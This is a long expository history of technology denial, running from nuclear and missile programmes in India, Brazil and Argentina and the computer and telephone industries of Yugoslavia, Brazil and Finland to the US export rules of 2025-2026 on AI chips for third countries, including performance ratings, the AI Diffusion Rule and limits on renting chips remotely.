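Even temporary denial can prevent a country from getting nuclear weapons. Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes years longer when a government has to design every plant itself, and the country's politics may change in the meantime. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, before either had built a weapon. If Brazil's generals had been able to buy good centrifuges in 1975, they might have had enough material for a bomb while they were still in power.

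Shortages also put pressure on weapons programs that continued. India smuggled heavy water, which suggests it did not have enough. Because other countries refused to sell it uranium for its power stations, the government had to choose between using its own uranium for electricity and using it for weapons. Other governments could see how the shortages were hurting India, which fits Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions has mainly deterred states that had not yet started weapons programs.

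The cryogenic engine dispute had a similar wider effect. In January 1993, under the threat of further sanctions, Russia adopted missile export controls in line with the MTCR. A month earlier, Russian officials at a Moscow airport had stopped more than 50 rocket scientists whom North Korea had recruited. Russia's space industry was desperate for money, and selling complete engine technology to India would have made the next customer harder to refuse. Keeping Russia out of the missile trade probably mattered more to the United States than withholding any technology from ISRO.

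Critics of denial point out that it also reduced foreign inspection. Tarapur and the first two Rajasthan reactors stayed under inspection because foreigners had supplied them. India built its next reactors itself, so the IAEA had no right to inspect them. The first enrichment plants in Argentina and Brazil were closed to inspectors because they too were built domestically. Denial also did not stop India's weapons program, which tested five more devices in May 1998. The 24 years between India's tests are poor evidence of a technical delay, because Indian prime ministers had political reasons to wait.

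The evidence is thinner for a further objection, that countries under embargo become exporters who ignore the rules. Argentina sold research reactors to Peru and Algeria, but both buyers accepted inspection and neither built a bomb. Avibras was a more dangerous exporter, but its rockets came from a program that the United States had helped to start, so earlier restrictions might have prevented the problem.

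The objection about inspectors is stronger, although continued sales would not have opened India's military plants to them either. Canada had supplied the CIRUS reactor in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. For that reactor, the conditions of the original sale mattered more than the later embargo. When suppliers offered uranium again in 2008, they required India to separate its civilian reactors from its military program and open them to IAEA inspectors. By 2017, 14 Indian power reactors were running under inspection, up from four before the agreement. Another eight used Indian uranium and remained closed to inspectors.

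## Computer and telephone industries in Yugoslavia, Brazil and Finland

India's rockets and reactors were built for the state, which could wait decades for them to work, but computer and telephone companies had to find buyers every year. In the 1970s and 1980s, Yugoslav firms built computers around American processors, Brazilian firms made personal computers behind a ban on imports, and Nokia of Finland sold digital telephone exchanges to the Soviet Union. Only Nokia later succeeded in open markets, although Western export controls affected its business more than they affected the Brazilian firms or, probably, the Yugoslav ones.

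### Yugoslav computers with American processors

Yugoslavia completed its first electronic computer, the CER-10, around 1960, originally for its nuclear program, but failed to build a computer industry from it. Miljkovic (2017), in *CER Computers as Weapons of Mass Disruption*, blames domestic causes, including conflicting economic policies, interference by the secret police, and federal money that went to Serbian companies with little economic justification.

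Western governments treated Yugoslavia more leniently than they treated the Soviet Union's allies, so it could import American computers and buy licences to build them. In 1978 Honeywell, then Yugoslavia's second-largest computer supplier after IBM, set up a joint venture called Ei-Honeywell with an electronics company in Niš and a Belgrade trading firm, Progres. Cvetković (2024) reports in *Computer Technology Transfer at the U.S.-Yugoslav Joint Venture Ei-Honeywell* that the Yugoslav Chamber of Commerce had guaranteed that American goods would stay in the country, but American officials learned that Progres was sending some of them to the Soviet Union. The officials became more cautious about Progres's licences but still let Honeywell's computers through. Cvetković takes this as a sign of how much the United States valued its relations with Yugoslavia.

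According to the director of Progres, Honeywell allowed the venture to export to Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. The venture planned to make 130 computers in 1981, 30 of them for foreign buyers, but delivered only 65 in all. It was short of foreign currency to pay for American parts. Its engineers tried to make multilayer circuit boards without Honeywell's help, hoping to sell them in the United States, but Honeywell's experts found the quality too low. By 1989 the venture had delivered about 800 computers to Yugoslav institutions, roughly 80 a year. It discussed business with Kuwait and India, but former sales staff told Cvetković that exports remained marginal.

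Iskra Delta, its main domestic rival, began as the local agent of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American minicomputer maker. Its staff learned how DEC's machines worked by maintaining them. According to *ISKRA DELTA*, an insider's history (Bufon, 2018), the company then bought DEC processors separately, combined them with disk drives from suppliers such as Ampex and Fujitsu, and sold the result as its own computer. It later made its own terminals, mainly to save foreign currency. Its Triglav computer, finished in 1985, could use any of three processor boards that Iskra Delta had designed around Intel, Motorola or DEC chips.

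Bufon thinks this was better than buying a licence, which usually covered a single ageing product and made exports practically impossible. The claim about exports is too sweeping, since Honeywell's licence allowed them, at least on paper. Buying parts also left Iskra Delta subject to American re-export controls.

Those controls could have affected Iskra Delta's largest foreign project, a computer network for the police of ten Chinese cities. Chinese officials saw the company's machines at a Zagreb trade fair in 1984, and the company connected the network in 1986. *Our Computers from the Karawanks to China*, an exhibition guide from the Slovenian computer museum Računalniški muzej, describes the system as Iskra Delta's own software running on modified American hardware. Kranjc's *Računalništvo in informatika v JLA* (2024) reports that the Americans wanted to know whether the company was exporting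 their components to China. Kranjc, a retired Yugoslav general, relies here on a book by Iskra Delta's former director, Janez Škrubej. Whatever the Americans concluded, they did not stop the project.

Neither Bufon nor Cvetković names a sale that a Yugoslav company lost because Washington refused a re-export licence. The controls may still have discouraged companies from bidding for some orders, and they gave American officials a reason to ask questions. But problems with money and quality limited exports from Niš even where Honeywell had permitted them.

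### Why Iskra Delta failed

Iskra Delta had grown from a few dozen people to more than 2,000 by the time it went bankrupt in February 1990. Škrubej believed that people working for the CIA in Slovenia and Belgrade had destroyed it. Kranjc adds that Honeywell's influence shut the company out of the Yugoslav army, as a kind of punishment for its success in China. Kranjc cites no documents for either claim, and his own account contains simpler explanations. The general in charge of army computing had close ties to the Niš company, and Iskra Delta's machines were not rated well in a 1988 exercise, which was held in shelters without proper climate control. Bufon recalls that the army kept demanding equipment completely independent of the West while buying nothing from Iskra Delta. The army did buy from Ei-Honeywell, whose computers were American designs.

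Commercial trouble is better documented than sabotage. A press report from the time of the bankruptcy, Čurin's *Iskra Delta pogreznjena v blato gospodarskega kriminala*, lists bills the Soviet Union had not paid, cancelled orders and a Serbian boycott. Dismissed workers blamed the managers, accusing them of moving the company's assets into private firms. The IT History Society points instead to delays with microcomputers and to freer imports, which ended the company's protection from foreign competition. The unpaid bills show that Iskra Delta had been able to sell in the Soviet Union but had difficulty getting paid.

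These explanations are compatible, but no one has established how much each contributed. *First Days of Delta*, a short history of the company, calls its downfall "not fully clarified". Even so, most of the likely causes were inside Yugoslavia, whose economy and federal institutions were failing at the same time.

### Brazil's market reserve

Brazil's personal computer industry developed behind import controls. The military government began protecting domestic manufacturers in 1977, and a 1984 informatics law reserved the small-computer market for them for another eight years. IBM and other foreign companies could make mainframes in Brazil but could not sell personal computers there.

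Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, notes that most studies credit the policy to nationalist officials who began writing such rules in the mid-1970s. The navy was also buying British frigates whose weapons depended on computers, and it did not want to rely on foreigners to maintain them. It feared future denial, so foreign controls may have somewhat influenced the policy even though suppliers were not refusing to sell. Another motive, unrelated to security, was to save foreign currency.

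The United States pressed Brazil to buy more American computers and software, the opposite of technology denial. President Reagan opened a trade investigation in 1985 and threatened tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian exports in 1987, after Brazil refused to let local companies license Microsoft's operating system. Brazil made some concessions, and the tariffs never took effect.

American security controls covered computers powerful enough for rocket design, and Brazil's space program gave officials a reason to be careful with them. Those machines had little to do with the market reserve. The United States had stopped controlling ordinary personal computers by 1985. Brazilian firms copied IBM and Apple designs, and by the mid-1980s their most popular machines were IBM clones with Intel chips.

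Mexico tried a milder policy than Brazil. According to Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, Mexico had some early success in persuading foreign companies to accept minority stakes in joint ventures to make microcomputers. Brazil limited foreign companies' influence for more than a decade.

### What protection cost Brazilian buyers

Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, found that Brazilian personal computers improved rapidly but were three to five years behind the best combination of price and performance available abroad. They estimated the loss to buyers at nearly 20 percent of what Brazilians spent on microcomputers. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), a working paper with the same title, describes the method and figures in more detail and gives a higher estimate of the loss.

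They collected newspaper price lists from October 1984 to July 1992, covering 513 Brazilian models. Average prices alone would have been misleading, because a computer sold in 1990 was much better than one sold in 1984. They therefore used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price:

*log of price = effect of the quarter + effect of the model's age + effects of its features + error*

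The features included memory, disk capacity, the type of processor and whether the price included a monitor. Doubling the memory was associated with a price about 28 percent higher. With the features accounted for, the regression's estimates for each quarter show how the price of an unchanged machine moved over time.

Luzio and Greenstein used an existing American study to estimate what the average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost in the United States. They put the American price at 53 percent of the Brazilian one, so Brazilian buyers paid about 87 percent more. They then updated the comparison with each country's rate of price change. By 1988 the American price was 79 percent of the Brazilian one, a Brazilian premium of about 27 percent.

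According to the working paper's summary, a similar computer cost 70 to 100 percent more in Brazil. That range fits 1984 but not the later years in the paper's table. The paper also reports that the lag in years generally widened until 1990, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking price gap. The mismatch is partly due to the Brazilian government freezing the official exchange rate for several months in 1986 and again in 1989, which distorted prices in dollars. The evidence that Brazilian machines were more expensive and well behind is convincing, but the exact price premium is uncertain.

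The loss to buyers follows from the price gap. Let *k* be the share of the Brazilian price that a buyer would have saved by paying the American one. Luzio and Greenstein assumed that demand rises by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Their figures then correspond to:

*loss = sales × k × (1 + 0.75k)*

The last term allows for the extra computers that people would have bought at lower prices. In 1984 sales were $126.5 million and *k* was 0.466, which gives a loss of about $79.6 million. Losses for 1984–1988 totaled $716 million, or 33 percent of spending on legal Brazilian machines, compared with nearly 20 percent in the published version.

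The working paper describes its estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out the benefits that better computers would have brought to the businesses using them. But the estimate assumes that Brazilians could have bought computers at American prices, without paying for shipping or tariffs. Brazilian manufacturers also gained some of what buyers lost, so the country as a whole lost less than the buyers did.

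Many of the extra costs came from the policy itself. Manufacturers had to buy Brazilian components, which cost about two to five times the international price. Large companies and government offices had to buy Brazilian computers because inspectors could easily catch them with illegal ones. Individuals often bought smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65 percent of the market in 1991.

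Brazilian firms' response to liberalisation is further evidence that protection had kept prices high. Fernando Collor promised during his 1989 presidential campaign to end the market reserve, and began dismantling it after taking office in 1990. Brazilian firms cut prices and dropped inefficient models. The quarterly fall in quality-adjusted dollar prices went from 4.6 to 15 percent. In Brazilian currency adjusted for inflation, which avoids some of the exchange-rate problem, it increased less, from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. Several firms declined sharply, and many of the engineers who kept their jobs ended up selling products for joint ventures with foreign companies.

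### Nokia and the DX 200

A digital telephone exchange turns speech into a stream of numbers and uses computers to route it to the right line. Nokia sold its version, the DX 200, first to the Soviet Union and later to Western countries. By the early 1980s, the company was probably the leading Western supplier of telecommunications equipment to the Soviet Union, whose network badly needed improvement. Soviet citizens made 1.7 billion intercity calls in 1985, compared with 37 billion made by Americans.

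Both superpowers regarded telephone networks as part of military command and control. CoCom's European members were less worried than the United States about selling such equipment, and did not agree to restrict it until 1984. In return, the United States agreed to loosen the restrictions in 1988, though manufacturing know-how remained controlled into the early 1990s. Finland was outside CoCom, but Nokia still needed American permission to re-export American components. Richard Perle of the Pentagon worried that neutral countries would take orders away from allied firms, in this market as in others.

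Nokia could expect little help from its own government. Jensen-Eriksen recounts that in autumn 1981 the Finnish embassy in Washington received permission to stop actively defending Finnish companies in licensing disputes. Diplomats feared the government would look responsible if a company broke the rules.

Nokia reduced the number of American components in the equipment it sold to Moscow, and its chief executive, Kari Kairamo, conducted his own diplomacy. He went hunting with Viktor Vladimirov, a senior KGB officer in Helsinki who could get messages to the Soviet leadership, and entertained the American ambassador and Perle. The Americans wanted assurance that Nokia would not pass on their technology, while Soviet officials worried that the West might use Nokia's equipment to listen to their calls. After a sailing trip in 1984, Perle wrote to Kairamo that he thought they could solve Nokia's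 problems with little damage to the company.

The United States worried more about joint production than about sales of finished telephone exchanges, because joint production could teach Soviet engineers to make their own. In practice, the Soviet side contributed little. A Soviet minister complained in 1987 that the DX 200 did not contain a single Soviet-made screw. This arrangement satisfied the Americans and also protected Nokia's know-how.

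Kairamo, the head of Finland's most important high-technology exporter, also chaired the Confederation of Finnish Industries, which helped to screen the company's trade. He went to Washington with the delegation that settled Finland's export controls in June 1987.

CoCom's restrictions may have helped Nokia by holding back competitors in member countries between 1984 and 1988. This is an inference from the rules, and Jensen-Eriksen gives no example of an order that Nokia won because its competitors were restricted. Nokia's Soviet sales clearly mattered. Martti Häikiö, who wrote a history of the company, argues that they prepared it to win orders for complete systems when Western European governments opened their telephone markets in the late 1980s.

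### Customers, components and competition

All three industries tried to use fewer foreign parts. Iskra Delta wanted to save foreign currency, Brazilian law required local components, and Nokia wanted fewer problems with American licences, although Finnish trade rules also favoured domestic content. Making or buying parts at home is therefore weak evidence that foreign technology was denied, unless there is also evidence of why a company did so.

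All three industries used Western technology, so access to components does not explain why only one succeeded either. They differed in how easily companies could pay for that technology and in what they had to buy instead. Yugoslav manufacturers ran short of foreign currency, and Brazilian manufacturers had to use expensive local parts. Nokia avoided some American components but could still choose among other suppliers.

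Finland had by far the smallest home market of the three. Brazil's was large enough for manufacturers to sell about 183,000 microcomputers in 1986, but they split these sales among a great many models and rarely exported. In *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, Batista (2010) judges the policy by its exports and considers it a good example of why such policies in Brazil have a "dreadful" reputation. Yugoslavia's market was smaller than Brazil's and also divided, because manufacturers in different republics built incompatible machines with different foreign partners and political backers.

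Exports gave Nokia sales that the Finnish market could not provide, and Finnish trade arrangements made selling to the Soviet Union safer for Nokia than for Iskra Delta. The Bank of Finland converted Nokia's rubles, while Iskra Delta had unpaid bills. The Soviet market was still protected in some respects, since Finnish exporters sold there under agreed quotas and established companies could often keep newcomers out. But Nokia also had to compete for Western customers, and by the time the Soviet Union collapsed, Nokia was selling them the same telephone exchange it sold to the Soviet Union.

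Export controls could still end a promising business. Rauma-Repola received enquiries from around the world about its deep-sea submersibles, and its chief executive thought the technology could become a major part of the company. It stopped building them after the two Soviet vessels because of American pressure.

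## US rules on AI chips for third countries, 2025-2026

The United States controls AI chips much as it controlled powerful computers in the 1990s. Officials rate each chip's performance, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the rating and the buyer's country. Current rules also take account of who owns the buyer and, since November 2026, who rents the chips after delivery. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which replaced the Bureau of Export Administration, issues the rules.

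### How officials rate an AI chip

The rating is called total processing performance (TPP), and its current definition dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. Each of these multiply-and-add steps counts as two operations:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers*

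Officials use the chip's theoretical peak speed. If the chip can work with numbers of several lengths, they use the length that gives the highest rating. They don't count the extra speed from sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, though manufacturers often include it in advertised speeds.

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 494.5 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

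*TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824*

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each operation then counts half as much, so its total processing performance (TPP) rating stays the same. The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit.

Officials add together the TPP ratings of the chips in a group, whereas under MTOPS they discounted the additional processors. A limit in TPP therefore converts easily into a number of chips.

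### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, the rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country but exempted transactions that BIS considered low-risk. It also extended US re-export controls to foreign-made chips produced with American technology, whatever their destination. Those controls matter because a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips.

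BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the Federal Register, sorted countries into three tiers, and the exemptions depended on a country's tier.

| Tier | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Finland, Ireland and Sweden | Few limits on companies based there |
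| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Austria, Poland, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Quotas and exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences normally refused |

The 1996 computer rules had put all five European neutrals in the top tier. This time Switzerland and Austria were in the middle tier, but neutrality does not explain the choices, because Poland, a NATO member, was also in the middle tier and neutral Ireland was in the top one.

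Exporters could fill small orders from tier 2 buyers without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a quota for the whole country. A company that met strict security requirements could also apply for trusted data-centre status, which BIS called "validated end user", and then import chips outside the quota.

| Way to buy in tier 2 | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
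| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Trusted company based in tier 2, by the end of 2027 | 5.064 billion | about 320,000 |

The country quota was therefore less restrictive than it looked if a local company could qualify for trusted status. According to a White House summary of the rule, governments could also double their quota, to about 100,000 chips, by signing an agreement to align their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Congress had offered countries outside CoCom a similar exchange in 1985.

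Companies based in tier 1 could get a more generous form of trusted status. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's ordinary quota.

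*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, criticised the rule's effect on tier 2 countries. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had based their AI plans on getting more computing power. CSIS warned that the rule might push such countries towards Chinese technology. The prediction remains untested, since BIS never enforced the rule.

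The tiers had a purpose that a ban on sales to China could not serve. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that the conditions for trusted status would have stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. It identifies possible loopholes only in small orders and the country quotas. Dishonest buyers could have made the small-order exception a large loophole, since ten front companies could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year.

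### Cancelled by press release

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its staff not to enforce it in the meantime and issue a replacement later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Trump administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule.

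On the same day, BIS warned that anyone using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking US export law, because it thought their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The penalties included fines, imprisonment and loss of access to American exports. Companies in tier 2 countries no longer faced a quota on American chips, but they now had a legal reason to avoid these Chinese chips, the main alternative.

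The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for eighteen months after Commerce announced its end, because the announcement did not repeal it. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes companies deciding for themselves how much legal risk to accept. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the announcement counted as a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

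The uncertainty also affected an older restriction. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer was in Singapore or Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older country-based requirements with a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, some exporters seem to have concluded that no restriction remained on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

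BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, in guidance telling exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales (BIS 2026). Until further notice, genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using chips they already had. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* concludes that an exporter could not rely on the buyer's location.

By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have been shipped in the previous year, according to an industry source quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but even 200,000 chips like the H100 would have been four times a tier 2 country's planned three-year quota. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. They may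 have been right about the law while exporters acted as if the gap existed.

### Sales to China itself

The United States relaxed its rules on direct sales to China while the position of third countries was still unsettled. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

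Those limits allow Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of 15,824, the same as the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. They exclude the later B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists further conditions. The exporter must certify that there are enough chips for American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Pillsbury adds that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers.

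The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a dealer in Singapore could not use it to resell H200s to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sales under the policy help Chinese companies with their immediate shortage of computing power but do not appear to have slowed China's effort to replace American chips. The sales may have made smuggling H200s less worthwhile, but they did not make newer chips in foreign data centres less attractive.

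Early in 2026 the press reported that BIS was drafting another rule with tiered reviews. In March the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) interpreted the two as a dual policy of tightening access to chips and promoting American systems. The rule BIS issued in November did not restore the three tiers.

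### Five named countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between companies within one of those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

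Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this licence requirement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemption is conditional on a monthly report. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one build data centres next to each other in Johor, the American company's supplier files reports, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence. A Malaysian university can still rent computing power from the American company, so the rule puts more pressure on local companies that want to own the hardware than on local customers.

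The November rule also restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which US regulations call D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explain. D:1 covers states that raise national security concerns. D:4 covers those that raise missile concerns, including much of the Middle East. D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Some countries belong to more than one group. The results for some of the countries in this history and their neighbours are as follows.

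| Destination | Tier in January 2025 | Licence required because of destination since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Ireland, Sweden | 1 | No |
| Austria, India, Switzerland | 2 | No |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 2 | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2 | Yes |
| China | 3 | Yes |

India and Brazil formally had the same terms in January 2025 but now have very different ones. An Indian university can buy H100s without a licence, as long as it does not pass them on or put them to a prohibited use. A Brazilian university could have imported up to 1,700 a year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. BIS has since repealed that exception and most of the rest of the rule, so a supplier would apparently need a licence to sell the university even a single server.

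BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: an exception for companies that make advanced chips, and the worldwide re-export control on foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Because of that control, a government cannot avoid American rules by ordering similar chips from a factory in Taiwan. BIS repealed the control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns during training.

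Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a customer's design is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that now need licences, which could affect countries that want to design their own chips. A Brazilian start-up, for example, may find it harder to get a foreign factory to make its chip, even if the chip is not restricted.

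### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could rent them in Malaysia, because American export law did not treat renting out a chip's computing power the same way as shipping the chip. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

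BIS has not declared renting to be an export. It has instead restricted what data centres may do with the chips they import. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, the limit is:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758*

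A data centre can therefore serve such customers with up to 758 H100s without a licence. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, about 21 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. With B200s, a data centre would reach the limit at 333 chips. If BIS does not change the limit, it will allow fewer chips with each new generation, as the MTOPS limits did in the 1990s.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

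- An operator has to count data centres together if it has linked them to share work and data as one system.
- The limit applies to changes in use. An operator that imported its chips for local customers needs a licence before it switches enough of them to Chinese ones.
- A foreign product normally escapes US controls if its American content is small enough. That exemption does not apply here, so building a restricted chip into a foreign server makes no difference.

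Companies can still rent unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. Operators will have to distinguish a Chinese retailer improving its recommendations from one training a general model, though both may use the same kind of chip. The rule that only weather forecasters could use India's Cray supercomputer was easier to apply.

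A Chinese company might also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, each of which would apparently be below the limit. Training one large model across separate companies' data centres would be slow and awkward, but the company could easily run many copies of a finished model there. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up computing power to be important subjects in public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

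Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. Morrison Foerster describe some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deals with Chinese customers as "contestable". So a Malaysian operator that signed a contract when BIS's published advice permitted renting could now face questions about that contract.

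### The case for the rule

The government argues that chips outside China can still be useful there. BIS says a company with enough computing power can train or run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. By this argument, the existing ban achieves little if Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia that they may not import into China. A BIS press release (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it as an important step against loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

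The licences for the five countries address the diversion of the chips themselves to China. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Public reports give some grounds for concern about Southeast Asia. WorldECR (2025) reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud during a US investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had evaded restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Investigators suspected that restricted chips had gone to Malaysia. According to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, press reports also linked a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI plans to alleged diversion.

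The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have reached China. US officials are investigating.

### Doubts about selection and enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for not publishing its evidence for each country. This criticism is strongest for Brazil. Publicly reported cases make Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand plausible choices, but those cases do not involve Brazil, which is far from the usual Asian trade routes and has not had a data-centre boom on Malaysia's scale. BIS may have secret intelligence about Brazil, or may expect smugglers to move there once Southeast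 Asia becomes harder to use. Without the evidence, the Brazilian government cannot easily tell what it must change to get off the list.

In the 1990s the Bureau of Export Administration had six stated criteria for assigning countries to tiers. The November rule has one, the risk of diversion. The reasoning for each country was not published in either case. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system or a ban on exports to particular companies. A government could therefore be penalised for what private traders do in its ports.

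Bureaucracy Times also raises the question of whether more licensing will help, since selling restricted chips on to China was already illegal. A smuggler who lies to an Nvidia dealer can also lie on a licence application. But licensing lets officials investigate the buyer before the chips leave, and it records who was supposed to have them. That should help much more against hastily created front companies than against an established local company that decides to cheat later. BIS has not explained how it will measure success, so it may be hard to tell whether a fall in known cases means less smuggling or better concealment.

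The limit on renting will probably be harder to enforce than the licences. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, as American officials did with exported computers in the 1990s, but to check who is using them they need customer records, ownership information and some idea of what each customer is doing. The Institute for Security and Technology had anticipated this in February, when it wrote that restricting remote access would require officials to manage how computing power accumulates and is used over time, rather than stop individual shipments. Data-centre operators in third countries will have to do much of this work, and they risk losing their supply of chips if they get it wrong.

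The way the government produced the rule raised further doubts. BIS put it into force before taking public comments. It also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text, although BIS will have to administer it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The officials who process licences may therefore have had less influence over whether the rule was practical.

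As of early December the rule was in force, and BIS could still change it in response to comments.

### Two models withdrawn worldwide

Countries that need no licence for chips can still lose access to American AI. In June 2026 a US government directive led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide. Users in allied countries lost access regardless of their country's former tier or how closely its export controls matched American ones.

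Withdrawing a model takes effect much faster than refusing to sell a chip. Chips that a country has already imported keep working when the rules change, and in May BIS had explicitly allowed data-centre operators to keep using theirs. Customers of a model that runs on its developer's systems hold no copy of it, so they lose access when it is withdrawn. A Swedish company with plenty of H100s could not have run either model on them without the weights. The June directive therefore gave allied governments a reason to want models they could run themselves, even if they could easily buy chips.

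## How third countries are responding to AI chip controls

Foreign governments first had to respond to the AI Diffusion Rule, which put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in a middle tier subject to chip quotas. On the day of its release in January 2025, two senior members of the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The protest may have contributed to the rule's cancellation in May, though American chip companies were also complaining. Because nobody ever had to comply with the quotas, there is little else to learn from how countries reacted.

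Southeast Asian governments have promised to enforce American rules, and Gulf states have negotiated for chips. Some buyers have considered Chinese products, and several countries are funding their own computing projects. The November 2026 rule was less than three weeks old in early December, so the evidence on it is mostly official statements and stopped shipments.

### Compliance in Southeast Asia

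Singapore's government issued a statement on 16 November, the day the United States announced the rule. It said Singapore does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials did not criticise the rule. They said they were discussing its details with the United States and asking affected companies about its likely impact.

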